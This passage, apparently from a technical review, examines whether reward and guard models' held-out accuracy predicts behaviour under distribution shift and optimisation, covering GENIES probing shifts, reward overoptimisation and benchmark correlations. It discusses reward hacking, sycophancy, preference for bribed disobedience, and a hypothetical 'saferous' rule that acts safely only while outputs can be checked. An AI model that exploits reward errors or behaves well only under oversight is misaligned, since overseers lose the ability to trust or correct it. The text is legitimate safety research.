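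If difficulty were the only cause, all nine models would probably lose accuracy but stay in roughly the same order, as the image classifiers did. The changed order and very uneven gaps are some evidence of contamination, or of a narrower kind of overfitting in which a model learns the style of public datasets without having seen the test prompts. But the different mix of prompts also changes the order, because it lowers the scores of models that rarely flag anything. In a better test, modelled on the re-collected CIFAR-10 images, researchers would gather new prompts by the same procedure as an existing public dataset, keep the same share of harmless ones, and have people check that the two sets are equally hard to label. Difficulty could not then explain a large drop in accuracy on the new prompts.

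## Can a classifier transfer well and still judge by the wrong feature?

A guard model could pass a fair test on newly gathered prompts and still follow the wrong rule, because a shortcut may predict the label as well in the new data as in the old. Suppose a reward model has learned to give high scores to whatever a competent, agreeable person would write. It will do well on Python problems, US history and recipes, since the answer that follows the instruction is usually the one such a person would give. It will fail when a user asks for something such a person wouldn't normally write, like three wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz.

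### Large shifts and probing shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts to test when reward models fail in this way. Each shift has a source dataset for fine-tuning and a target dataset for testing. Each example contains an instruction and two responses, one of which follows the instruction better, so guessing scores 50%. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, which they fine-tuned on about 650 examples at a time. Both the model and the training sets are small by current standards (Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs).

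Some of the shifts, called extreme, are large but don't target any particular wrong rule. The model might be trained on cooking questions and tested on mathematics, or go from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The others, called probing shifts, test whether the model prefers answers that repeat human misconceptions, flatter the user or give in to a bribe. In a simplified bribery example, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, "even though if you did you would receive $100".

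ChatGPT wrote at least part of most datasets, so label quality is a concern. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. Agreement was only 61% on a set of Reddit comments, where the task is to predict which comment got more votes.

On the extreme shifts, the reward models often did well. After fine-tuning on Python problems, LLaMA-30B scored 84% on US history (one caption in the paper gives 90%). But similarly narrow fine-tuning gave very uneven results on the probing tests:

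| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Best accuracy when trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% |
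| Pattern puzzles | Sycophancy | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The last column suggests that the model could make nearly all these judgements. Fine-tuning on Python raised accuracy on both of its probing tests, so the model may have learned something about following instructions. But if it had learned only that, it would not score 84% on history and 42.4% on requests for a wrong answer.

### Elicitation and differential elicitation

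Accuracy on a target mixes up what fine-tuning achieved, what the model could do already, and what it can't do at all. Clymer and colleagues separate these with two measures:

$$\text{El} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

$S$ is accuracy on the target after fine-tuning on the source. $T$ is the best accuracy that any of their methods reached after training on target data, which serves as an estimate of what the model is capable of. (Where the target contained a cue that gave away the answer, they measured $T$ on a cleaned version.) $Z$ is the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. An ordinary language model has no score for quality, so they let it choose the response with the higher average log probability per token:

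$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

This is the same as choosing the response with the lower *perplexity*, $e^{-L(r)}$, which measures how improbable the text is under the model.

For the Python model and requests for a wrong answer, $S$ is 42.4%, $Z$ is 18.4% and $T$ is 95.2%. Elicitation (El) is therefore 42.4/95.2, or 45%, and differential elicitation (DE) is 24.0/95.2, or 25%. The fine-tuned model still chose the wrong response more often than not, although a DE of 25% looks like a success. Random guessing would have given a DE of 33%, because the untuned model did so much worse than chance. DE measures how much fine-tuning helped, so a developer deciding whether to trust the result also needs the accuracy.

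The formula can also be used to check the paper's best-known example. Clymer and colleagues write that LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions, prefers blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offers $100 for disobeying. They report a differential elicitation of 2% for this case. With $Z$ at 48.3% and $T$ at 91.9%, that implies an accuracy of about 50%, so the model chose the obedient response about half the time. This is a serious failure, but it is not a preference for disobedience. The same model failed much more clearly when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. Its differential elicitation was −9%, which implies an accuracy of about 10%, so it chose the correct answer about 90% of the time despite the instruction.

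### Better in-distribution, no better elsewhere

Clymer and colleagues compared several ways to turn a language model into a reward model. *LoRA*, the standard method in their comparison, fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Mass mean shift* resembles the mass-mean probe described earlier but uses only the 48 attention heads (components of the network) that best predict the source labels.

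| Method | In-distribution accuracy | DE, 15 benchmark shifts | DE, extreme shifts | DE, probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.94 | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Mass mean shift | 0.86 | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | −1% | −24% | 8% |

The first two columns show the contrast that the paper emphasises. LoRA was more accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of data, so a developer who chose by in-distribution score would choose it over mass mean shift. But mass mean shift gained three times as much on the benchmark. Matching $T$ on every shift would give 48%. Like a logistic probe, LoRA may rely more on quirks of its training data than mass mean shift does.

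However, Clymer and colleagues selected the 15 benchmark shifts for variety and because models did not generalise well across them with standard fine-tuning, which here means LoRA. Any method that makes somewhat different mistakes would probably look better than LoRA on such a list. The two methods tied on the extreme shifts as a whole, and the gap on the probing shifts was five points. Even on the benchmark, almost two-thirds of mass mean shift's lead came from a single shift, in which the better answers are shorter in training and longer in the test. On that shift, differential elicitation was 0% for LoRA and 63% for mass mean shift, and guessing would have given about 52%.

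Mass mean shift did no better than chance, or barely better, on six of the 15 shifts, but because the shifts were selected, this doesn't show how often reward models fail on unfamiliar data. The comparison with guessing on the probing shifts is more informative. LoRA's 9% is almost the same as the 8% for a coin flip, although these shifts were also selected, since somebody designed each one to expose a suspected failure.

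When Clymer and colleagues replaced about 1% of the source data (six of 650 examples) with examples from the target, accuracy on the target changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. The exception was the shift from short to long answers, where the model still chose by length even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule. As with Tu and colleagues' minority examples, the number of counterexamples needed depends on which rule the model has to stop using.

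### Why the mistakes resemble the untuned model's

Across the 69 shifts, a reward model's accuracy on the target correlated at 0.7 with the untuned model's accuracy. The two also tended to fail on the same examples. They agreed on 70% of target examples, while the reward model was right on 66%, so its choices matched the untuned model's slightly more often than they matched the response that followed the instruction.

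This needs an explanation, because a reward model has no built-in preference for probable text. Its last layer starts with random weights, and swapping the labels in the training data would reverse its choices. Differences in ability don't explain it, since $T$ was close to 100% for most targets and hardly correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning.

One hypothesis is that reward models use low perplexity as a shortcut. There are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to be harder to predict. The lower-perplexity response was the correct choice for 78% of source examples in the extreme shifts and 67% in the probing shifts. A reward model could learn this rule from the source data and apply it to the target data.

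Clymer and colleagues tested two consequences of this hypothesis and found little support for either. If models learn the rule from the source data, they should follow it more closely when it works better there. But the rule's accuracy on the source only weakly predicted how many mistakes the two models shared on the target (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers also trained on sources where the more surprising response was usually correct. A model that used perplexity as its cue should have learned to prefer surprising text, which would make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. They found no correlation. They don't rule out the hypothesis, because many of these reversed sources were narrow and had other easy cues, such as a phrase that recurs in the preferred responses.

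Clymer and colleagues' alternative explanation is that pretraining makes some features more *salient*, meaning easier for fine-tuning to pick up. A model pretrained on internet text already represents whether a passage sounds helpful or agreeable. If that feature predicts the labels, the fine-tuned model uses it, and its choices resemble those of the untuned model because helpful-sounding text is also common text. Clymer and colleagues say their results support this explanation only weakly. The reversed sources are also a problem for it, because one might expect a model trained to prefer surprising answers to learn the opposite of the salient feature.

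Larger models did better on only some of the shifts. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the extreme shifts rose with size, and faster than the untuned model's did. Average accuracy on the probing shifts did not improve. A simple explanation is that larger models are better at recognising a good ordinary answer, which helps only when the instruction asks for one. The larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with the untuned model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely less on such cues.

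The accuracy of small models predicted where larger ones would fail. Across the 69 shifts, the correlation with LLaMA-30B's accuracy was 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for LLaMA-7B and 0.95 for LLaMA-13B. A developer could therefore look for failures on a smaller model first, at least within a tenfold range of sizes.

### Newer evidence on what pretraining leaves behind

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the GENIES shifts on current reward models, though a longer search might turn one up. The most relevant new evidence on salience comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. Each model then scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest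 thing ever is. The Llama model gave higher ranks to words about achievement and ability, and the Gemma model to words about love and friendship. The original language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both with that many. A published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, although their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text.

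These results make the salience hypothesis more plausible because they show that pretraining still influences a reward model's preferences after much more training than Clymer and colleagues used. They also agree with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, in which the initial weights determine the output wherever the training data doesn't, since ordinary preference data contains few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. But neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show that inherited preferences make a reward model worse at recognising which response follows an instruction. It also doesn't explain how fine-tuning determines which feature a model uses when several predict the labels.

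### Two rules that agree on every dataset

More held-out datasets would not necessarily have exposed the failures in GENIES. If two rules give the same labels on every example in every dataset, no score on those datasets can show which one a classifier follows. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with the invented word "saferous", defined as "safe while $E$, dangerous otherwise". Here $E$ is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. Training an AI system on safe responses therefore also trains it on saferous ones, and the data doesn't determine whether the system learns to be safe or saferous.

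The same argument applies to a guard model. Let $E$ be "a person could have checked this output". The intended rule flags dangerous outputs, while the rival rule does so only when $E$ holds and reverses its labels otherwise. Every labelled dataset consists of outputs that a person did check, so both rules earn the same score on all of them. Bayes' theorem shows what this means for a tester who wants to know which rule the model learned:

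$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid \text{results})}{P(R_2 \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{results} \mid R_1)}{P(\text{results} \mid R_2)}$$

$R_1$ is the intended rule and $R_2$ is the rival. When both give the same labels on every test example, the last fraction is 1, so the test does not change the odds. Ten more datasets of checked outputs would not change them either if the two rules also agree on those.

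Ebtekar and colleagues also give a counting version, one of the "No Free Lunch" theorems. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs, each labelled safe or unsafe, and a classifier is trained on the labels of $m$ of them. Then $2^{n-m}$ complete labellings fit the training data, and any unseen input is safe in exactly half of them. Without some reason to favour certain labellings, the data doesn't support either label for an unseen input.

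A record of past successes does not remove this difficulty either. Suppose a training method has produced classifiers that transferred well to 20 datasets, and the developer expects the same on the 21st. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument applies again, with whole problems in place of single inputs, because every possible 21st problem is compatible with the first 20.

### How far inductive bias helps

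The usual reply is that no real learner treats all labellings as equally likely. Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and these biases are often good in practice. If Miller and colleagues' image classifiers had extrapolated at random, their ranking by accuracy would not have stayed nearly the same after a shift in the inputs.

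Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and ask which bias is justified. Their answer starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. It gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so "saferous" gets less weight than "safe" because its definition has to include $E$. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, "safe" is favoured by about a million to one before any test.

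What counts as short depends on the programming language, so they measure length relative to all the information the learner can already access. They prove that no other predictor can do much better than this ideal one unless it contains additional information about the data. The theorem assumes unlimited computation and doesn't guarantee that the ideal predictor will be right. They cite some evidence that neural networks also tend to learn rules with short descriptions, but they leave open how strong this tendency is.

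This reply works well against contrived rules but much less well against the shortcuts that developers actually meet. For a model pretrained on internet text, "sounds like a good answer on the internet" may well be a shorter rule than "follows the instruction", and then the inductive bias favours the wrong rule. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss a similar case, an image classifier that identifies water birds by the water behind them. They argue that if even the ideal learner would make this mistake from the same data, the algorithm is not at fault, and the developer should work out what information leads people to a better conclusion and supply it.

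So experiments can partly settle whether a reward model's inductive bias is good enough. A probing shift is the right kind of experiment because the intended rule and the shortcut disagree on it. No number of ordinary held-out examples could show which rule the model follows, since both rules give the same labels there. Suppose a model that follows the intended rule labels each probing example correctly 95% of the time, and one that follows the shortcut does so 5% of the time. Each correct label then multiplies the odds in favor of the intended rule by 19, and three independent ones multiply them by almost 7,000.

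But a probing shift only tests for the rules that its designer thought of. The LLaMA model trained on pattern puzzles scored 94.4% on sycophancy and 13.2% on questions with a tempting wrong answer, so a model that passes one probe may fail another. A probing shift also needs examples that people can label. For outputs that nobody can check, Clymer and colleagues propose relying on analogy. They argue that a reward model that generalises from simple mathematics to university problems is more likely to generalise to problems beyond human experts, much as a part that survives a wind tunnel is more likely to survive flight. Engineers can compare wind-tunnel results with real flights, but developers can't make the equivalent comparison until somebody finds a way to check the harder outputs.

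### Probing newer reward models

More recent probing tests are narrower than GENIES but use newer models. The results on RM-Bench's Hard split showed that newer reward models can also do worse than guessing when style and correctness conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model relied on superficial patterns and did badly on EvalBiasBench, another probing test, while their distilled model did considerably better.

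In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics by deleting the question and leaving only the solution. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without a reward model, 66.5% with one, and 66.1% when the reward model was given only the solutions. Most of the benefit therefore came from judging the solution on its own.

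The researchers conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and don't really understand the problem. The first claim is well supported, but other results in the paper count against the second. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting the question did. A model that compares the solution with the question should react this way, since a correct solution becomes wrong when the numbers change. The models also may not have needed the question in the selection test, because all 16 candidates were attempts at the right problem and solutions often restate its key facts. A better test would include a flawless solution to a slightly different problem, which would be coherent but wrong for the question asked.

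Developers can also train on examples of this kind. *Crome*, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), uses a language model to identify the qualities that should matter for an answer, then generates pairs of answers that differ in only one of them. It adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels these as ties, so nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance. The paper reports average gains of up to 5.4% on RewardBench and better results on reWordBench, a robustness test. But once a developer has trained on one kind of probing example, new examples of that kind are an in-distribution test, so she needs a different probe to find out whether the model has learned the intended rule.

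## Do held-out scores predict what happens when a model is optimised against the classifier?

Optimisation can expose a wrong rule that the classifier has learned and nobody thought to test for, because it favours high-scoring outputs whatever the reason for their scores. Nearly all the measurements concern reward models, since these are the classifiers that developers most often optimise against. A reward model's held-out accuracy predicts fairly well how it will do at picking the best of a few answers, but much less well how a language model trained on its scores will perform.

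### How selection changes the inputs

The simplest form of optimisation is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the top score. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers to medical questions recommend a dangerous dose, and the reward model happens to score those answers above all others. The user then sees a dangerous answer whenever at least one of the $n$ is dangerous, which has probability

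$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

This is 1% for $n = 10$, about 10% for $n = 100$ and 63% for $n = 1{,}000$. The chatbot still writes dangerous answers at the same rate, but with $n = 1{,}000$ the selected answer is usually a dangerous one.

A test on ordinary answers would barely reveal the problem. If the reward model errs only on pairs with exactly one dangerous answer, which make up 0.2% of random pairs, its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%.

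The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, that every prompt carries the same risk, and that a dangerous answer always gets the top score. If the risk is instead concentrated, so that one prompt in 100 gets dangerous answers 10% of the time and the others never do, the average is still 0.1%, but the overall chance of choosing a dangerous answer can't rise above 1%. If dangerous answers scored no better than typical ones, the chance would stay at 0.1% for every $n$.

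A much less accurate reward model can be safer to optimise against. Suppose true quality $X$ is normally distributed around zero, and the reward model's score $\hat x$ is $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$ with a quarter of the variance. This model ranks only about 85% of random pairs correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with a given score, which here is

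$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x = 0.8\,\hat x$$

Each extra point of score corresponds to 0.8 points of quality, however high the score. The best of 1,000 answers is on average 2.9 standard deviations better than a typical one. So the reward model with 85% accuracy keeps helping, while the one with 99.8% accuracy picks a dangerous answer most of the time. Accuracy weights each error by how often it occurs among ordinary answers, but the result of optimisation depends on errors among the highest-scoring ones.

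Training a language model against a score shifts its outputs in the same direction, though gradually. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes an early example from before learned reward models, when researchers trained text generators on metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference text. Some of these models wrote text that scored well but wasn't fluent.

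### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

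They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the optimised model $\pi$ and the initial model $\pi_0$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is 0 when the two models write every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on $n$. The chosen answer's percentile $u$ among the initial model's answers has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

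$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two simple formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which sets how quickly the gold score rises, and its own $\beta$, which sets how strongly it later falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score peaks at a KL of 4, or $n \approx 147$, and raising $n$ further makes the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold score well.

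Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly with parameter count, and for RL the researchers could keep $\alpha$ constant while $\beta$ fell, which means the gold score peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly changed the KL at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty during RL, which developers often use to prevent overoptimisation, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

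Independent noise like that in the 85% example can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls, because with such noise a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

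They also tested this question directly. They hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Results at $n = 1{,}000$ gave what they call "some weak evidence" for this. Held-out loss may be a worse guide for a developer comparing reward models from different sources, because the proxies in this test all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes.

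### Later measurements

These experiments used GPT-3 models and a gold standard that was itself a reward model, but later work has found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, the RL formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This is consistent with the concern that removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on others.

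Overoptimisation also appears when correctness can be tested directly. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had reward models choose among up to 32 solutions to programming problems and checked the chosen solutions with automatic tests. For many of the reward models, adding candidates eventually made the chosen solutions worse. A flawed gold model can't be the reason, because the tests determined correctness.

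The most detailed recent measurement concerns the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, $K$ is the KL allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. A KL of $K$ allows a search over roughly $e^K$ answers, while $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ normally distributed values is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above average, and the bound takes $N$ to be the smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln(2pM)$,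 further optimisation can't raise the bound and may exploit the reward model's errors.

Extra data therefore raises the limit slowly. When $K$ is large enough for the data to set the limit, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37% if $p$ is 1 and by 84% if $p$ is 0.01.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They selected among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and also tried reweighting those answers to approximate ideal RL with a KL penalty. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95 to 99% of its variation. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

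The experiment increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the amount and variety of data grew together. Some of the gain may have come from variety, as in Liu and colleagues' truthfulness probes. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best amount of optimisation, which a developer can't do without good labels for the optimised outputs. They did not train a language model with RL, so the formula is untested for the case where overoptimisation matters most.

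### Why low error does not guarantee a good result

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical account of the problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They compare a reward model's average error on its data distribution with the *regret* of the policy trained on it (the policy is the model being optimised). If $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward of policy $\pi$, its regret is

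$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret.

A simplified version with a single prompt shows how both results can hold. Let the true rewards of the possible answers run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the data. Suppose first that every possible answer makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the data. To prefer a bad answer to the best one, the reward model's errors on those two answers must add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Two such errors contribute at least $\delta$ times that difference to the average, so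 the regret is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 equally common answers, an average error of 0.0001 limits the regret to 0.1. An average error of 0.001 gives no guarantee, because the reward model could be completely wrong about one answer and right about the other 999.

Suppose some answer with a true reward of 0 makes up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can be correct everywhere else, score this answer just above the best one, and still have an average error of about $\varepsilon$ or less. A policy that maximises the learned reward will then always give the worst answer. This can happen when a bad policy's outputs are so rare in the data that errors on them hardly affect the average.

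Language models easily meet this condition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{469}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so $\delta$ is far too small for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the initial model, as developers often do. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal policy is

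$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. Suppose dangerous answers make up 0.1% of the initial model's output and all other answers have equal scores. If the dangerous ones score $6.9\lambda$ higher, they make up half of the trained model's output. The penalty therefore helps only if the reward model's error is small compared with $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the bad answers' rarity.

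The theorem shows that a reward model can have low error and still make harmful mistakes, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. A low-error model whose mistakes happen to be harmless also satisfies the theorem's conditions, so researchers have to measure how often the harmful case arises.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

The usual test is to score several reward models on a benchmark, optimise a language model against each one, and correlate the benchmark scores with the quality of the results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues did this in a fully synthetic setting. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels randomly flipped, then treated each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They optimised a language model against each of those nine and measured what share of the achievable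 gain in the gold model's score it obtained.

Frick and colleagues instead used human judges. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on preferences from nine leading reward models. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the results.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the most reward models. On most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. To measure the effect of optimisation, the study had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven established tests.

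*R-Align* (2026) compares the accuracy of LLM judges on three benchmarks with the performance of policies trained with those judges as reward models.

| Study | Optimisation | Outcome | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | Seven established tests | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | Gold score | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | RL | Gold score | 0.64 |
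| Frick and colleagues | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| *R-Align* | RL | Average performance after training | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The best-of-n correlations are high, but they may not hold under strong optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 corresponds to a KL of only 1.8. In the example with dangerous answers, the best of 16 would be dangerous 1.6% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of 1,000. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger models were usually right and left the reward models little to choose between.

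Wen and colleagues' figures may also be higher than a developer should expect. Random label flips mostly make a reward model noisier, and noise is the less harmful kind of error. Two reward models with equal accuracy but different *shortcuts* could differ much more in their results. Even in their experiments, policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy had quite different outcomes.

The correlation of 0.77 for human votes is based on only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many possible measures with the same nine outcomes, so the best of them probably looks better than it would on new reward models. Accuracy on the original *RewardBench* (2024) correlated negatively with the votes, but the researchers had picked models that did well on that benchmark, so its scores varied little. Four of the nine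 trained chatbots received slightly lower ratings than the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

### Why the results for reinforcement learning disagree

Malik and colleagues' RL experiment shows how much the choice of reward models affects a correlation. They used 17 reward models to train a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. The untrained model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Correlations calculated from the paper's individual scores are:

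| Reward models included | With best-of-16 result | With PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without three that were deliberately made bad | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine good ones that match the policy | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Removing three reward models reverses the sign of the correlation between benchmark score and PPO results. Those three scored between 6% and 42% on the benchmark and led to poor policies, so including them mainly shows that very bad reward models produce bad policies. A developer choosing among plausible candidates would learn more from the second row, where higher scores went with worse trained models.

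The reversal comes from a mismatch between reward model and policy. Nine reward models came from the same line of Tulu models as the policy and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 50% to 69%, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, so the benchmark scores didn't usefully distinguish them. Three others were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored higher on the benchmark, between 69% and 73%, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 56.4, little better than no training. Another two came from a Tulu model but were trained on different prompts, and their results fell in between.

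The Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at picking one answer out of 16, so the same reward models can be the best choice for one use and nearly useless for another. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, so the weakness is not specific to their own benchmark. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model related to their own policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

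Their results are still of little use for judging overoptimisation, because they reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would be scored at its peak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives more information about the course of training. It reports that RL with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable and gave better results. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better models, and their susceptibility to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

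Narrow ranges of judge accuracy explain part of the disagreement between studies. In *R-Align*, the judges' accuracy on one benchmark varied only from 73% to 76%, which would make any correlation hard to detect. A score that also considers whether a judge's reasons are sound correlated much more strongly with the training results on that benchmark, at 0.947. The paper proposes this score itself, so an independent test on other judges would make the result more convincing.

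Where a reward model makes errors also matters. Wen and colleagues built test pairs from answers of different quality. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the better answer was of middling quality and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it was most informative when the better answer was among the best and the worse one was middling. They suggest this is because PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks very good answers. Similarly, Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompts predicted the human votes better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

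### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be a poor training signal for RL, because RL uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Best-of-n uses only the order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's own answers similar scores, true reward rises slowly during policy-gradient training, the family of RL methods that includes PPO.

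A small example shows why. Suppose a chatbot gives one of three answers to a question, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Dangerous | 1% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B wrongly prefers the dangerous answer to the mediocre one. If the chatbot has one adjustable parameter $\theta_i$ for each answer, the training signal for answer $i$ is

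$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

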